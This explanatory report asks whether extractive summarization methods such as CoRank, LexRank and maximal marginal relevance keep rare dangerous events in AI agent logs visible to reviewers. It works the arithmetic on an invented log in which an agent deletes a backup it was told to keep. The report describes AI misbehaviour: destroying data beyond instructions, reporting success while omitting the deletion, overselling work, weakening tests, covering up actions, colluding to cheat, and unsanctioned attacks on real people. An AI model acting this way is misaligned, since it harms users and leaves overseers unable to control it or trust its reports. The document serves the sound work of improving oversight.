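# Can extractive summaries of AI model logs keep rare but dangerous behaviour visible to human reviewers?

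## What are model logs, and why can reviewers not read them all?

Extractive summarization shortens a text by copying out a few of its sentences. In one common version, a program groups similar sentences, ranks them, and keeps a few that together represent the whole text without much repetition. Companies that build AI models and institutes that test them hold more records of model activity than anyone can read, so extractive summarization is an obvious technique to try. But if a model behaves well ten thousand times and does something dangerous once, the dangerous part is a tiny fraction of the record, and a method that selects typical sentences may leave it out.

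### What a log holds

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) uses "log" for any record produced by using an AI system. This includes prompts and replies, the model's written reasoning, its calls to tools such as a web browser or a command line, the tools' outputs, and metadata such as timestamps and error codes. A transcript is the chronological log of one conversation or one agent run. An agent is a model that works in a loop, choosing its own next step and using tools until it finishes the task or reaches a length limit, so its transcript can contain hundreds of steps without human input.

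Suppose a company asks an agent to free 40 gigabytes on a server but keep the weekly backup. The transcript starts with the operator's standing instructions and this request. It then records the agent's reasoning that it should find the largest folders, a command that lists folder sizes, and the resulting list. The agent clears a cache with `rm -rf /srv/cache`, a command that deletes a folder without asking for confirmation. It checks the disk and finds 31 gigabytes free. It then runs `rm -rf /srv/backup/db`, `rm -rf /srv/backup/files` and `rm -rf /srv/backup/mail`. The server prints nothing, as is normal when a deletion succeeds. The agent finishes with the message "Done. The server now has 52 GB free." This is true, but the agent doesn't mention that it deleted the backup.

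A transcript like this could come from deployment, where customers or a company's own staff put the model to real use, or from an evaluation, where a tester sets the task. Evaluation logs often include a task description and a score that a reviewer can sort by. Developers also keep logs of training episodes, which don't fit neatly into either category.

### How much there is to read

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had nine models attempt 71 cybersecurity tasks ten times each, which produced 6,390 evaluation logs, or transcripts. Most held between 100 and 800 messages, and many ran past 10,000 words. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* compares many of them to an entire novel in length.

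At 250 words a minute, a 10,000-word log takes 40 minutes to read. If logs averaged that length, the batch would contain about 64 million words and take one person 4,260 hours to read, or roughly two years of full-time work with no holidays. A log as long as an 80,000-word novel would take more than five hours, so the true total may well be higher.

By September 2026, the AI developer Anthropic had searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs that its Claude models had reached the internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a first automated pass flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. A person looking at each transcript for one minute would need about 4,000 working years to get through all 481 million, and about 77 for the flagged ones alone.

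Experts therefore read only a small fraction of the logs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes safety tests of the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, reports manual review of hundreds of transcripts, while the team generated tens of thousands for targeted evaluations. Dubois and colleagues say that reading everything in a large dataset is impractical. They recommend reading a sample, with some transcripts read in full and others only at the start and end. A reviewer who read only the start and end of the server transcript would see a sensible request and a report of success.

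Much of this text is also repetitive. In about 30% of the transcripts from one model in AISI's batch, 95% of the model's messages were variants of an apology for being unable to comply. Across 710 attempts, that model called the tool for submitting answers 60,000 times, often just to enter a refusal. Reviewers don't need to read every repetition, so a short summary of a very long log looks feasible.

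### From log to digest

An extractive summary consists only of passages that a program copies from the source. An abstractive summary is new text, which a language model now usually writes. Extractive summaries appeal for safety work because each line is something that a person or model wrote or a tool returned, and a reader can trace it to its place in the transcript. Copying cannot add events that are not in the transcript, but the summary can still mislead by leaving things out.

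Logs contain commands and tool output as well as prose, so this report uses "log sentence" for the unit that a summary selects, which can be one sentence, one command or one line of tool output. The digest is the extractive summary that a human reviewer reads in place of the logs, and its budget is the maximum number of log sentences it may contain. To compare log sentences, a program turns each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. Texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. A cluster is a set of log sentences that an algorithm has grouped as similar, typically because their embeddings are close.

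Recall is the share of dangerous items that a method finds or keeps. If a log contains ten dangerous items and the digest includes four of them, recall is 40%.

### How rare the dangerous cases are

Rare behaviour is behaviour that appears in a very small share of a model's logs, and this report is about the dangerous kind. Several organisations published counts in 2026, and the rates differ by orders of magnitude.

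The research organisation Transluce examined about 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) reports on two misbehaviours in these sessions: overselling, where the agent makes its work look more complete or better checked than it is, and monitor evasion, where it weakens a test or a review process without the user's permission. A language model judged each session against a written rubric. A case counted as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going straight into a live product.

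The headline figure of around 2% for each behaviour comes from only part of the data. Among roughly 5,000 sessions from SWE-chat, a public dataset, the judge found severe monitor evasion in 1.9% and severe overselling in 1.8%. Among roughly 3,600 of Transluce's own sessions, the figures were 0.0% and 0.1%. Across both sets combined, each rate is closer to 1%. The rates evidently depend a great deal on who uses the agent, for what, and with which model.

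AISI found a higher rate under harsher conditions, in an evaluation that it halted in July 2026. It gave agents open internet access, switched off the developers' misuse filters, and had the agents attack a simulated computer network in 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the 122 runs, or 8%. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) places those 17 in nine of the model's 43 runs, about one in five. The remaining run was by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and AISI found no such actions in the other five models' 44 runs.

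In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. AISI's evaluators turned to the transcripts only after its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from.

Other counts are far lower. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 cybersecurity evaluation runs and found three incidents, spanning six runs (about one run in 23,500), in which Claude had reached the open internet and got into other organisations' systems, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't "perfectly aligned" after AI models went rogue* (2026). In internal use of Fable 5.1, Anthropic caught the model working around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single responses from the model), and preparing to launch further agents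 with permission checks disabled in fewer than 0.001%. In the system card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic puts clear cover-ups, in which the model concealed something it had done, at fewer than one in a million transcripts from its coding tool.

The lowest of these figures include only what automated monitors caught, so the true rates could be higher. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a model can answer safely throughout a small trial and still reveal dangerous information once it handles billions of requests. Anthropic concedes that some behaviours are too rare for any feasible number of test investigations to characterise well.

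Sessions, runs and completions are also much larger than the unit that goes into a digest. Suppose one transcript in 10,000 contains a dangerous act, each transcript holds 400 messages, and three messages record the act. The reviewer is then looking for three messages among 4 million.

### What a rare item looks like

Rarity alone does not settle whether a summary will catch something. A lot depends on how the item reads next to everything around it.

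Some rare items are easy to spot. Transcripts of a simulated network attack are mostly commands and error messages, so a human reader would notice a friendly note written to a stranger under a false name. The note's embedding probably also lies some distance from the others.

Other items look routine. The command `rm -rf /srv/backup/db` differs by a word or two from the harmless cache deletion before it, and is dangerous only because of what the user requested many lines earlier. Anthropic describes a real case like this from its testing of Mythos Preview. A researcher made an ordinary request, asking an early version of the model to end one evaluation running on a server. The model did so in a way that took down all similar evaluations for all users, despite specific warnings to be careful.

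Other items are scattered across several lines. One agent in Zhang's data noted in its reasoning that it had removed a failing test, then told the user that it had converted the integration tests. Programmers can have good reasons to do either, so a reader can recognise the misconduct only by comparing the two lines, and a digest that kept only one of them would show nothing wrong. The pieces can even be in different transcripts. Greenblatt (2026) reports that in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used a shared message board to help each other cheat.

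### Silent dropping

Every digest leaves out most of its source. Silent dropping happens when a dangerous item is left out and nothing in the digest indicates that it is missing. A reviewer who sees only fifty lines of test results and folder listings cannot tell whether the log also contains the three backup deletions. If the digest included a line such as "214 delete commands not shown", the deletions would still be missing, but the reader would know where to look.

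A search can fail in much the same way. Anthropic used an automated search to select the roughly 141,000 transcripts it scanned before its first announcement in July 2026, but the search missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. The company discovered the gap only in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, an outside evaluator. The missed transcripts included a fourth incident.

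### The example log

We can use a small invented log to work out exactly what a selection rule does to a rare item. The log holds 10,000 sentences from a coding agent's work, sorted into 21 groups.

| Content | Groups | Log sentences per group | Total | Share of log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine: test results | 1 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 50% |
| Routine: folder listings, software installations, progress notes and other chores | 19 | 263 | 4,997 | 49.97% |
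| Dangerous: deletions of a backup that the user had told the agent to keep | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0.03% |

The budget is 50 sentences, so the reviewer sees one log sentence in every 200. That is enough for one sentence from each of the 21 groups, with 29 left over. The summary therefore has room for the backup deletions, and whether they appear depends on the rule for selecting sentences. Including one of the three deletions would be enough, since a single `rm -rf /srv/backup/db` gives a reviewer who knows the user's instruction a reason to open the transcript.

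The method has an easier task in this example, because three in 10,000 is 400 times the share in the calculation with 4 million messages. The example also assumes that the three deletions form their own group, but an algorithm might well group them with the harmless deletions that any coding agent routinely makes.

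## How does clustering and ranking choose sentences for a summary?

Clustering and ranking methods compare sentences with each other and give a high score to a sentence that resembles many others. The earliest summarization programs instead scored each sentence by itself, using its position in the text, the frequency of its words, or certain key phrases. Researchers developed most of the methods described here on news articles.

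Researchers usually describe the aim as coverage, which is how much of the source at least one selected sentence represents, and diversity, which is how little the selected sentences repeat one another. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2009), in *Enhancing Diversity, Coverage and Balance for Summarization through Structure Learning*, also ask for balance, meaning that a summary should give the different aspects of a document about equal weight.

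### From similar sentences to a network

All of these methods need a number for how alike two sentences are. The older approach counts the words in each sentence and gives rare words more weight. If a collection has N documents and a word occurs in n of them, the word's weight is

idf = log(N / n)

so a word that appears in every document has a weight of zero. Each sentence becomes a list of numbers, one for each word, and the program computes the cosine between two lists x and y:

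cos(x, y) = Σ xᵢyᵢ / (√Σxᵢ² · √Σyᵢ²)

The cosine is 1 for sentences with the same words in the same proportions, and 0 for sentences with no words in common. Newer methods compute the cosine on embeddings, so two sentences can score high even if they share no words.

*LexRank* (Erkan and Radev, 2011; first published in 2004) turns these numbers into a network. Each sentence is a node, and a link joins two sentences if their similarity exceeds a threshold. The simplest ranking counts each sentence's links, which depend heavily on the threshold. In an example with eleven sentences about weapons inspections in Iraq, one sentence has links to eight of the other ten at a threshold of 0.1, five at 0.2 and none at 0.3.

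LexRank improves on the simple count by giving more weight to links from sentences that are themselves central. The score p of a sentence u is

p(u) = Σ p(v) / deg(v)

where the sum runs over the sentences v that have a link to u, and deg(v) is the number of links that v has. Erkan and Radev wanted to guard against a stray article on a different topic, whose sentences resemble each other and so push up each other's counts. They take it as obvious that such sentences don't belong in a general summary. That makes sense for a folder of news stories, where the stray article is probably a filing error, but in a model log the stray material could be what the reviewer is looking for.

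### CoRank, step by step

*CoRank* (Siddiqui, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) combines a network of this kind with clustering. The program builds the network, finds groups of related sentences, called communities, and takes sentences from the largest communities.

To build the network, the program scores each pair of sentences with a weighted sum of their statistical and semantic similarity. It links pairs whose score reaches a threshold and uses the score as the link's weight. A low threshold links almost every pair, and raising it keeps only the links between strongly similar sentences.

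The clustering stage groups the links between sentences, not the sentences themselves. Communities can overlap because a sentence with links in two of them belongs to both. In a coding agent's log, a line reporting that a test failed after a software installation could belong with both the test results and the installations.

To find out which links belong together, the program lists the links around each one and compares the lists. Siddiqui and colleagues illustrate this with a small network of ten nodes and 18 weighted links. The list for the link between nodes 1 and 2 contains that link and the four others that touch either node. The list for the link between nodes 1 and 3 also has five entries. Four links appear on both lists, with a total weight of 27, and the six links that appear on at least one list have a total weight of 34. The similarity of the two links is 27/34, or 0.79. This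 measure is the weighted Jaccard similarity:

J(x, y) = Σ min(xᵢ, yᵢ) / Σ max(xᵢ, yᵢ)

The formal definition also includes neighbours of neighbours, although the figures in the example follow from the immediate neighbours alone. If two links have a similarity below a second threshold, 0.5 in the example, the program removes each from the other's list. It repeats the comparison with the revised lists until they stop changing, which takes four rounds for the ten nodes.

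Each final list gives a set of sentences, namely those that its links touch. Many of these sets are nearly identical or very small, so the program merges them, using a measure called conductance:

conductance of a set = links leading out of the set / link ends inside the set

A low value means the members connect mostly to each other. In the example, nodes 1 to 4 have six links among themselves and three that lead elsewhere. The set contains both ends of each internal link and one end of each outgoing link, 15 ends in total, so the conductance is 3/15, or 0.2. If a set holds more than half of all the link ends in the network, the program divides by the number of ends outside it instead. The program merges two sets only if the combined set has a lower conductance than either set alone. The ten-node network ends up with five overlapping communities, and the two largest have seven nodes each.

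The program can now select sentences. It takes the largest community and finds the sentence with the highest weighted degree, which is the total weight of its links to other members:

d(i) = Σ w(i, j), summed over the other members j of the community

The method adds this sentence to the summary, removes it from its community, finds the largest community again, and repeats until the summary is full. In the example, it selects node 1, whose links add up to 20, and then node 7 from the other community of seven. Each selection removes only one sentence from a community, so a very large community can supply many sentences in a row.

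Siddiqui and colleagues state the premise behind this: "Larger subtopics in a document carry more importance than the smaller subtopics." This is close to the opposite of the balance that Li and colleagues asked for. It also fits poorly with a warning in CoRank's own problem statement that choosing by relevance alone can miss important subtopics that get little space. Clustering was evidently meant to solve this problem, and it does separate the subtopics, but the selection rule then ranks them by size.

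### How researchers scored the summaries

The tests used news articles from the Document Understanding Conference (DUC), a series of summarization competitions. The 2001 set has 309 articles in 30 groups and the 2002 set has 567 in 59, with summaries of 100 words. To score a summary, Siddiqui and colleagues used ROUGE, a program that measures how much of a human-written summary's wording also appears in the automatic one. Lin, in *ROUGE* (2004), defines the basic measure as

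ROUGE-N = matching n-grams / n-grams in the human summary

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words. Both measure recall of words from a reference text, not recall of dangerous events.

Lin gives an example of what such a count can miss. Suppose the human summary is "police killed the gunman". The sentences "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" both contain three of its four words and one of its three adjacent word pairs ("the gunman"). They get the same ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 scores, though they describe opposite events. Lin proposed other versions of ROUGE that take more account of word order, but Siddiqui and colleagues report ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2.

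Researchers accepted a measure as crude as ROUGE mostly because human evaluation took so long. Lin estimates that even a simple human evaluation on the scale of DUC would take more than 3,000 hours. Lin checked whether ROUGE was a reasonable substitute by comparing each system's average ROUGE score with its average score from human judges. An average over dozens or hundreds of summaries can rank systems sensibly, but it is weak evidence of whether a particular summary left out a particular fact.

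CoRank did well by this measure when Siddiqui and colleagues compared it with 13 other methods. The table shows LexRank and the only two methods that beat CoRank on any test, FEOM and MA. Both are evolutionary algorithms, which improve a summary through many rounds of variation and selection.

| Method | ROUGE-1 recall, 2001 | ROUGE-1 recall, 2002 | ROUGE-2 recall, 2001 | ROUGE-2 recall, 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
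| CoRank | 0.4725 | 0.4906 | 0.2011 | 0.2306 |
| LexRank | 0.4468 | 0.4796 | 0.1989 | 0.2295 |
| FEOM | 0.4773 | 0.4658 | 0.1855 | 0.1249 |
| MA | 0.4486 | 0.4828 | 0.2014 | 0.2284 |

On single words, CoRank beats LexRank by about 6% on the 2001 articles and 2% on the 2002 articles. On word pairs the difference is around 1% or less, and the paper gives no margins of error. The paper attributes the results to the weight CoRank gives large subtopics and to its coverage and diversity. That is plausible for news, because people who write reference summaries also tend to concentrate on the main story. But CoRank also differs from LexRank in its similarity measure and clustering, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of its selection rule.

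### A summary that missed the news

Siddiqui and colleagues also give an example of CoRank applied to a single CNN article. The article's opening sentences describe North Carolina's first reported case of chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. The rest covers the virus more generally: where it occurs, how American tourists bring it home from the Caribbean, its symptoms, and which mosquitoes spread it.

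CoRank found 23 communities in the article and kept three sentences. One says that the virus occurs mainly in Africa, East Asia and the Caribbean, and that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has been watching it. Another says experts expect it to start spreading within the United States eventually. The third says it can cause joint pain and has been a known public health concern for some time.

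The human summary begins with North Carolina's first case and mentions that the virus is not deadly. CoRank's summary leaves out both facts and doesn't mention North Carolina at all. A program that copied the first three sentences of the article would have included the state's first case.

This is probably because the article reports the new case only briefly, while many sentences discuss the virus, the Caribbean and the United States using some of the same words. These sentences have more links, so they rank higher. Communities overlap, so three sentences could in principle represent many of the 23, but the selection rule doesn't check whether they do.

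The paper nevertheless gives this summary a ROUGE-1 recall of 0.82, which seems very high for a text that omits the main news. The program appears to have compared characters instead of words, because the three published recall scores are exactly 192/233, 120/232 and 57/231, and the human summary is 233 characters long. Counted by word, 21 of the 37 words match, for a recall of about 0.57. The DUC scores are in the normal range for word counts, so the error probably affects only this example. Even the corrected score gives no special weight to the missing fact, because "North Carolina" counts as two words out of 37 however important it is to the article.

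### Penalising repetition

CoRank avoids repetition indirectly, by moving between communities. An older approach, maximal marginal relevance (MMR), explicitly penalises repetition. In *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*, Carbonell and Goldstein (1998) designed it for both search results and summaries. A companion paper, Goldstein and Carbonell's *Summarization* (1998), gives the example of a reporter who searches for airline disasters and gets more than thirty articles in a row about the same crash. All of them are relevant, but only the first few are useful.

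MMR builds the list one item at a time. If S is the set of sentences selected so far and q is the user's query, the program next takes the sentence i with the highest value of

λ · sim(i, q) − (1 − λ) · max sim(i, j), where j ranges over the sentences in S

The first part of the score measures a sentence's relevance to the query, and the second subtracts a penalty for its similarity to the closest match among the sentences already selected. The user sets the weight λ between 0 and 1. If λ is 1, the program ranks sentences by relevance alone, and if λ is 0, it considers only how different they are from those already selected. If there is no query, the program uses the average of the document instead, so it treats sentences typical of the document as relevant.

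Suppose λ is 0.5 and the digest already contains one line of test results. A second line of test results has a relevance of 0.9 and a similarity of 0.95 to the selected line, so it scores 0.45 − 0.475, or −0.025. A line about a software installation has a relevance of 0.5 and a similarity of 0.2, so it scores 0.25 − 0.1, or 0.15. The program selects the installation line, even though it is less typical of the log.

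Carbonell and Goldstein's evidence for MMR was modest. Five undergraduates compared it with ordinary relevance ranking, and four chose MMR for the final search task. In a test on single documents, the share of relevant sentences in the summary did not differ significantly between λ values of 1, 0.7 and 0.3. Carbonell and Goldstein also say that ordinary relevance ranking is very appropriate when relevant items are few or the user needs very high recall. A safety reviewer searching for a rare behaviour is in that situation, provided there is a query that describes the behaviour.

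With λ at 0, MMR becomes a procedure known in geometry as farthest-first traversal. It starts from any point and keeps adding the point farthest from everything selected so far. If d is the distance between two sentences, the next selection is the sentence i outside S with the highest value of

min d(i, j), where j ranges over the sentences in S

The farthest-first rule ignores how many sentences a group contains. The worst-represented sentence is the one farthest from its nearest selected neighbour, and the rule guarantees that this distance is at most twice the smallest possible for the same budget. The guarantee requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, such as straight-line distance between embeddings, meaning that a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route.

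### Scoring the whole summary

MMR scores one sentence at a time. Lin and Bilmes (2011), in *A Class of Submodular Functions for Document Summarization*, instead write down a score for the entire summary and look for the set of sentences that maximises it:

F(S) = L(S) + λ · R(S)

Here L measures coverage, R rewards diversity, and λ sets the balance between them.

One way to measure coverage is to add up the similarity between every selected sentence and every sentence in the source. This tends to produce summaries that concentrate on a small part of the text, because ten selections from the same large topic all earn full credit. Lin and Bilmes therefore put a ceiling on the credit:

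L(S) = Σᵢ min( Cᵢ(S), α · Cᵢ(V) ), where Cᵢ(S) = Σ w(i, j) over the sentences j in S

V is the whole source, w(i, j) is the similarity between two sentences, and α is a number between 0 and 1. Cᵢ(S) measures how well the summary covers source sentence i. Once Cᵢ(S) reaches a set fraction of its maximum, selecting more sentences similar to i no longer increases the score for covering i. On the DUC 2004 articles, this cap substantially improved ROUGE-1 (here a combination of recall and precision), from 32.4% with the uncapped sum to 38.7%.

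A related measure, facility location, credits each source sentence only for its single best match in the summary:

L(S) = Σᵢ max w(i, j), where j ranges over the sentences in S

Facility location is named after the problem of placing a few warehouses so that customers are close to at least one. It adds up how well the summary covers each sentence, whereas farthest-first is based only on the sentence covered worst.

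For diversity, Lin and Bilmes first divide the source into clusters P₁ to P_K. They give each sentence j a reward r and take the square root of the total within each cluster:

R(S) = Σₖ √( Σ rⱼ over the selected sentences j in cluster Pₖ )

Because of the square root, a sentence adds less to the total when the summary already contains others from its cluster. Suppose the summary contains one sentence, with a reward of 4. Adding a sentence with a reward of 9 from the same cluster brings the total to √(4 + 9), or about 3.6. Adding a sentence with a reward of 4 from a new cluster brings it to √4 + √4, or 4, so the program picks the sentence from the new cluster. Lin and Bilmes note that this term can favour outlying material that the coverage term might ignore. In their experiments, however, a sentence's reward, r, is its average similarity to the whole source, so an unusual sentence starts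 with a small reward.

The combined score reached 38.9% on the DUC 2004 articles, compared with 37.9% for the best system in the original competition. Coverage alone scored 38.7%, so the diversity term added little by this measure.

### What the greedy guarantee promises

Finding the best set of sentences is impractical because there are too many possible sets. For the 10,000-sentence example log with a budget of 50, the number of possible digests has well over a hundred digits. Lin and Bilmes instead use a greedy algorithm, which repeatedly adds whichever sentence raises the score most. Mathematicians have proved that this works reasonably well for some scores.

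The score must have two properties. It must be monotone, meaning that adding a sentence never lowers it. It must also be submodular, which means that returns diminish: a sentence adds at least as much to a small summary as to a larger one that contains it. In symbols, if A is a subset of B and v is a sentence outside both,

F(A + v) − F(A) ≥ F(B + v) − F(B)

If both properties hold and the summary has a fixed number of sentences, the greedy result satisfies

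F(greedy) ≥ (1 − 1/e) · F(best) ≈ 0.63 · F(best)

The greedy summary gets at least 63% of the highest possible score, and usually much more. If the budget is a number of words instead, the practical version of the algorithm has a weaker guarantee of about 39%. MMR has no such guarantee, because with its penalty for repetition, adding a sentence can lower the total score.

The guarantee covers only the score. A digest can reach more than 99% of the best possible score and still omit a small group of sentences, if that group contributes less than 1% of the total. The best-scoring digest could omit it too. Lin and Bilmes say that the guarantee is useless if the score is wrong for the task. They chose their scoring function to suit news summaries and tuned its settings for high ROUGE scores.

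Later work has varied the score. *Unsupervised Multi-document Summarization with Holistic Inference* (2023) also rates a whole set of sentences at once, but subtracts a penalty for redundancy:

M(S) = I(S) − λ · R(S)

In this formula, R is redundancy and I is importance. The method computes importance from a network of sentences, much as LexRank does.

### One sentence per cluster

A simpler rule divides the source into as many clusters as the budget allows and takes one sentence from each. The usual clustering algorithm is k-means. It starts with k provisional centres, assigns every sentence to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its sentences, and repeats until the assignments settle. The program then selects from each cluster P the sentence i with the lowest value of

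d(i, μ), where μ is the average of the embeddings in P

*Towards automatic extractive text summarization of A-133 Single Audit reports* (2019) applies this idea to financial audits, ranking the sentences on each topic by how close they are to the centre. *Unsupervised Extractive Dialogue Summarization in Hyperdimensional Space* (2024) does something similar for conversation transcripts, using k-medoids, a variant in which each centre must be an actual sentence, so the centres form the summary. The method relies on the hypothesis that the most important sentences lie at the centres of clusters.

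This rule guarantees every group in a log a place in the digest only if the clusters match the groups, and they may not match even when the groups are clean and well separated. K-means chooses centres that keep the average squared distance low, so it can place several centres in one large, varied group while merging small groups with their neighbours.

Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2015), in *Clustering Sentences with Density Peaks for Multi-document Summarization*, remove the need to choose the number of clusters. They give each sentence a density, which is the share of all sentences whose similarity to it exceeds a threshold. They also give it a diversity score:

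diversity(i) = 1 − max sim(i, j), where j ranges over the sentences denser than i

The final score multiplies density, diversity and a term that favours short sentences with many distinct words, so a high-scoring sentence must be similar to many others but very different from any denser one. On the DUC 2004 articles, this method scored 39.1% on ROUGE-1, slightly above Lin and Bilmes's method at 38.9% and LexRank at 37.8%. These scores are so close that the choice of method hardly matters for news, at least as measured by ROUGE.

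### Running cost on a large log

The choice matters much more once the source is a log instead of a news article. Siddiqui and colleagues put the worst-case running time of CoRank at

O(|E|³) + O(|V|²)

where |E| is the number of links and |V| the number of sentences. This notation means that, for large inputs, the time grows no faster than the cube of the links plus the square of the sentences. An article with 30 sentences has at most 435 links, which is no trouble for a computer.

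If each sentence in the example log is linked to every other sentence in its group and to none outside it, there are about 13.15 million links, 12.5 million of them among the 5,000 lines of test results. The cube of 13.15 million is about 2.3 × 10²¹, and a machine doing a billion steps a second would take about 72,000 years to do that many steps.

This worst case is very pessimistic because it assumes as many rounds of comparison as there are links, while the ten-node example needed only four. But even one round compares every link with every other, or about 86 trillion pairs. At a billion pairs a second, that takes a full day, and in the largest group each comparison involves two lists of roughly 10,000 links. A team could reduce the computation by raising the similarity threshold or removing duplicate lines beforehand. Without such measures, CoRank is not practical for a log of even 10,000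 sentences, and developers have logs many times larger.

The other rules need less computation. The density method of Zhang and colleagues compares every pair of sentences, so its running time grows with the square of the number of sentences. It makes 50 million comparisons for the example log and about 8 trillion for a log of 4 million messages. Farthest-first selection compares each sentence only with those already selected. With a budget of 50, it needs about 500,000 comparisons for the example log and 200 million for the larger one. A single round of k-means with 50 clusters needs about the same number.

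### Where the method is used now

Extractive selection is still used as a component of other systems, although language models now write most summaries. *Summaries as Centroids for Interpretable and Scalable Text Clustering* (2025) builds it into k-means. Every few rounds, the program writes a short summary of each cluster's text and uses the embedding of that summary as the cluster's new centre. In the extractive version, it ranks the cluster's sentences by their closeness to the average, or with TextRank, a network method similar to LexRank, and joins the top few into the summary. A person can then read a few lines of original text to see what each cluster contains.

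## What happens to a rare group of sentences under each selection rule?

On the example log, some rules add a backup deletion to the digest by the 21st pick, while others add none of the three until almost no routine sentences are left. The pick numbers below are original calculations, not results from a published paper. The log is invented and has one routine group of 5,000 sentences, nineteen routine groups of 263 each, and a dangerous group of 3.

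The similarities are simple so that the arithmetic is exact. Two sentences from the same group have a similarity of 0.8, and two from different groups have a similarity of 0. A sentence also has a similarity of 0.8 with itself, except where noted. The program picks one sentence at a time, and the result is the pick at which the first deletion appears. A reviewer with a budget of 50 sees only the first 50 picks, but counting further shows how late the first deletion appears under a rule that misses it.

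Random selection is a useful baseline. In a shuffled log, the first of the three deletions turns up at about the 2,500th pick on average. The chance that 50 random sentences include at least one deletion is

1 − (1 − 50/10,000)³ ≈ 0.015, or 1.5%

A reviewer would do better with a random sample than with any rule that scores below this.

### Rules that favour typical sentences

CoRank does much worse than random selection. In the example log, each sentence is linked to all the others in its group and to none outside it, so each group becomes one community. The program doesn't merge these communities, because a community with no outgoing links already has the lowest possible conductance.

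Because the program always picks from the largest remaining community, it reaches the dangerous group only when every other one has shrunk to three sentences:

(5,000 − 3) + 19 × (263 − 3) = 4,997 + 4,940 = 9,937 picks

All 21 communities then tie for largest, so the first deletion appears between picks 9,938 and 9,958. The 50-sentence digest contains only test results and leaves out another 4,950 of them.

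A lone sentence has even less chance of being selected than a rare group. Siddiqui and colleagues build communities from links, so a sentence with no link above the threshold joins no community, and the program can never select it. If the agent had deleted the backup with one unusual command instead of three similar ones, CoRank would have left that command out at any budget.

Several other rules also put the deletions last. A program that counts links picks all 5,000 test results, then the 4,997 other routine sentences, and reaches the first deletion at pick 9,998. Coverage without a ceiling gives the same order, because every additional test result adds 5,000 × 0.8 = 4,000 to the score and a deletion adds 3 × 0.8 = 2.4. The density method of Zhang, Xia and colleagues, which multiplies density by diversity, also reaches the first deletion at pick 9,998. Even a repeated test result scores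 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, while the first deletion scores 0.0003 × 1 = 0.0003.

LexRank gives every sentence the same score if all sentences start with equal scores, because every sentence within a group has the same number of links. The choice of the top 50 is then arbitrary. If the program breaks ties at random, the chance is the same 1.5% as for a random sample.

### The reward inside the diversity term

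If every sentence had the same reward, Lin and Bilmes's diversity term would put a deletion in the summary within the first 21 picks. A second pick from a group would add only about 41% as much as the first, so the program would pick one sentence from each of the 21 groups before picking a second from any of them.

The reward that Lin and Bilmes used, average similarity to the whole source, is far from equal. For a sentence from a group of n, it is

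r = 0.8 × n / 10,000

or 0.4 for a test result, about 0.021 for a sentence from a smaller routine group, and 0.00024 for a deletion. If the digest already has m sentences from a group of size n, one more adds √r × (√(m+1) − √m). This beats a first deletion as long as

√(m+1) − √m > √(3/n)

The left side is close to 1/(2√m), so the rule picks roughly n/12 sentences from each group before it picks the first deletion. The exact counts are 417 test results and 22 sentences from each of the nineteen smaller groups. The first deletion is therefore pick number 836, after 417 + 19 × 22 = 835 others.

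The 50-sentence digest contains 28 test results and 22 sentences from the other routine groups, with at least one from each. It looks varied enough that a reviewer might take it for a fair cross-section of the log.

The calculation assumes one cluster per group, which favours the deletions. Lin and Bilmes used one cluster for every five sentences in their generic summaries. If the routine groups are split into clusters of that size, picking from each cluster earns a separate reward. Even the fifth sentence from a cluster in a smaller routine group then adds 0.034, more than twice the 0.015 that the first deletion adds, so the deletions come last, at pick 9,998.

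Lin and Bilmes's coverage term behaves differently because it has a ceiling. A group of n sentences reaches the ceiling after αn picks. On news articles, Lin and Bilmes tried values of α up to 20 divided by the number of sentences, which is 0.002 for the example log. At that value, the test results reach their ceiling after ten picks and each smaller routine group after one, so the first deletion appears at pick 30. It adds only 0.0144 to a score of about 42,000, and it is picked only because every other candidate adds exactly zero. In a real log, many routine sentences would still be slightly below their ceilings, and a pick that raised any of them could add more than the deletion does.

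The full method adds the two terms. With a ceiling at α = 0.002, their weight of 6 on the diversity term and one cluster per group, it first selects a deletion at pick 617.

### Where maximal marginal relevance changes its answer

Under maximal marginal relevance (MMR), the outcome depends on the weight λ that the user gives to relevance. Suppose there is no query and the program takes a sentence's average similarity to the log as its relevance. Once the digest contains a test result, another one scores

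0.4λ − 0.8(1 − λ)

and a first deletion scores 0.00024λ, with no penalty because nothing like it is in the digest. The deletion wins if λ is below 0.8/1.19976, or about 0.667. The program then takes one sentence from each routine group, in order of size, and a deletion at pick 21.

Just above 0.667, the rule picks all 5,000 test results and one sentence from each smaller routine group before it picks a deletion, so the first deletion moves from pick 21 to pick 5,020. Above about 0.975, the penalty for repetition is too weak to delay even the smaller routine groups, and the first deletion moves to pick 9,998.

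The value of λ above which the summary leaves out a deletion depends on how the program measures relevance. If relevance is the cosine between a sentence and the average embedding of the log, a test result scores about 0.87 instead of 0.4, and the switching point falls to about 0.48. Under either measure, the summary includes a deletion when λ is 0.3 and leaves it out when λ is 0.7 or 1. Carbonell and Goldstein found no significant difference between these three values, so a developer who tuned λ on ordinary summaries could end up on either side of the switching point without noticing.

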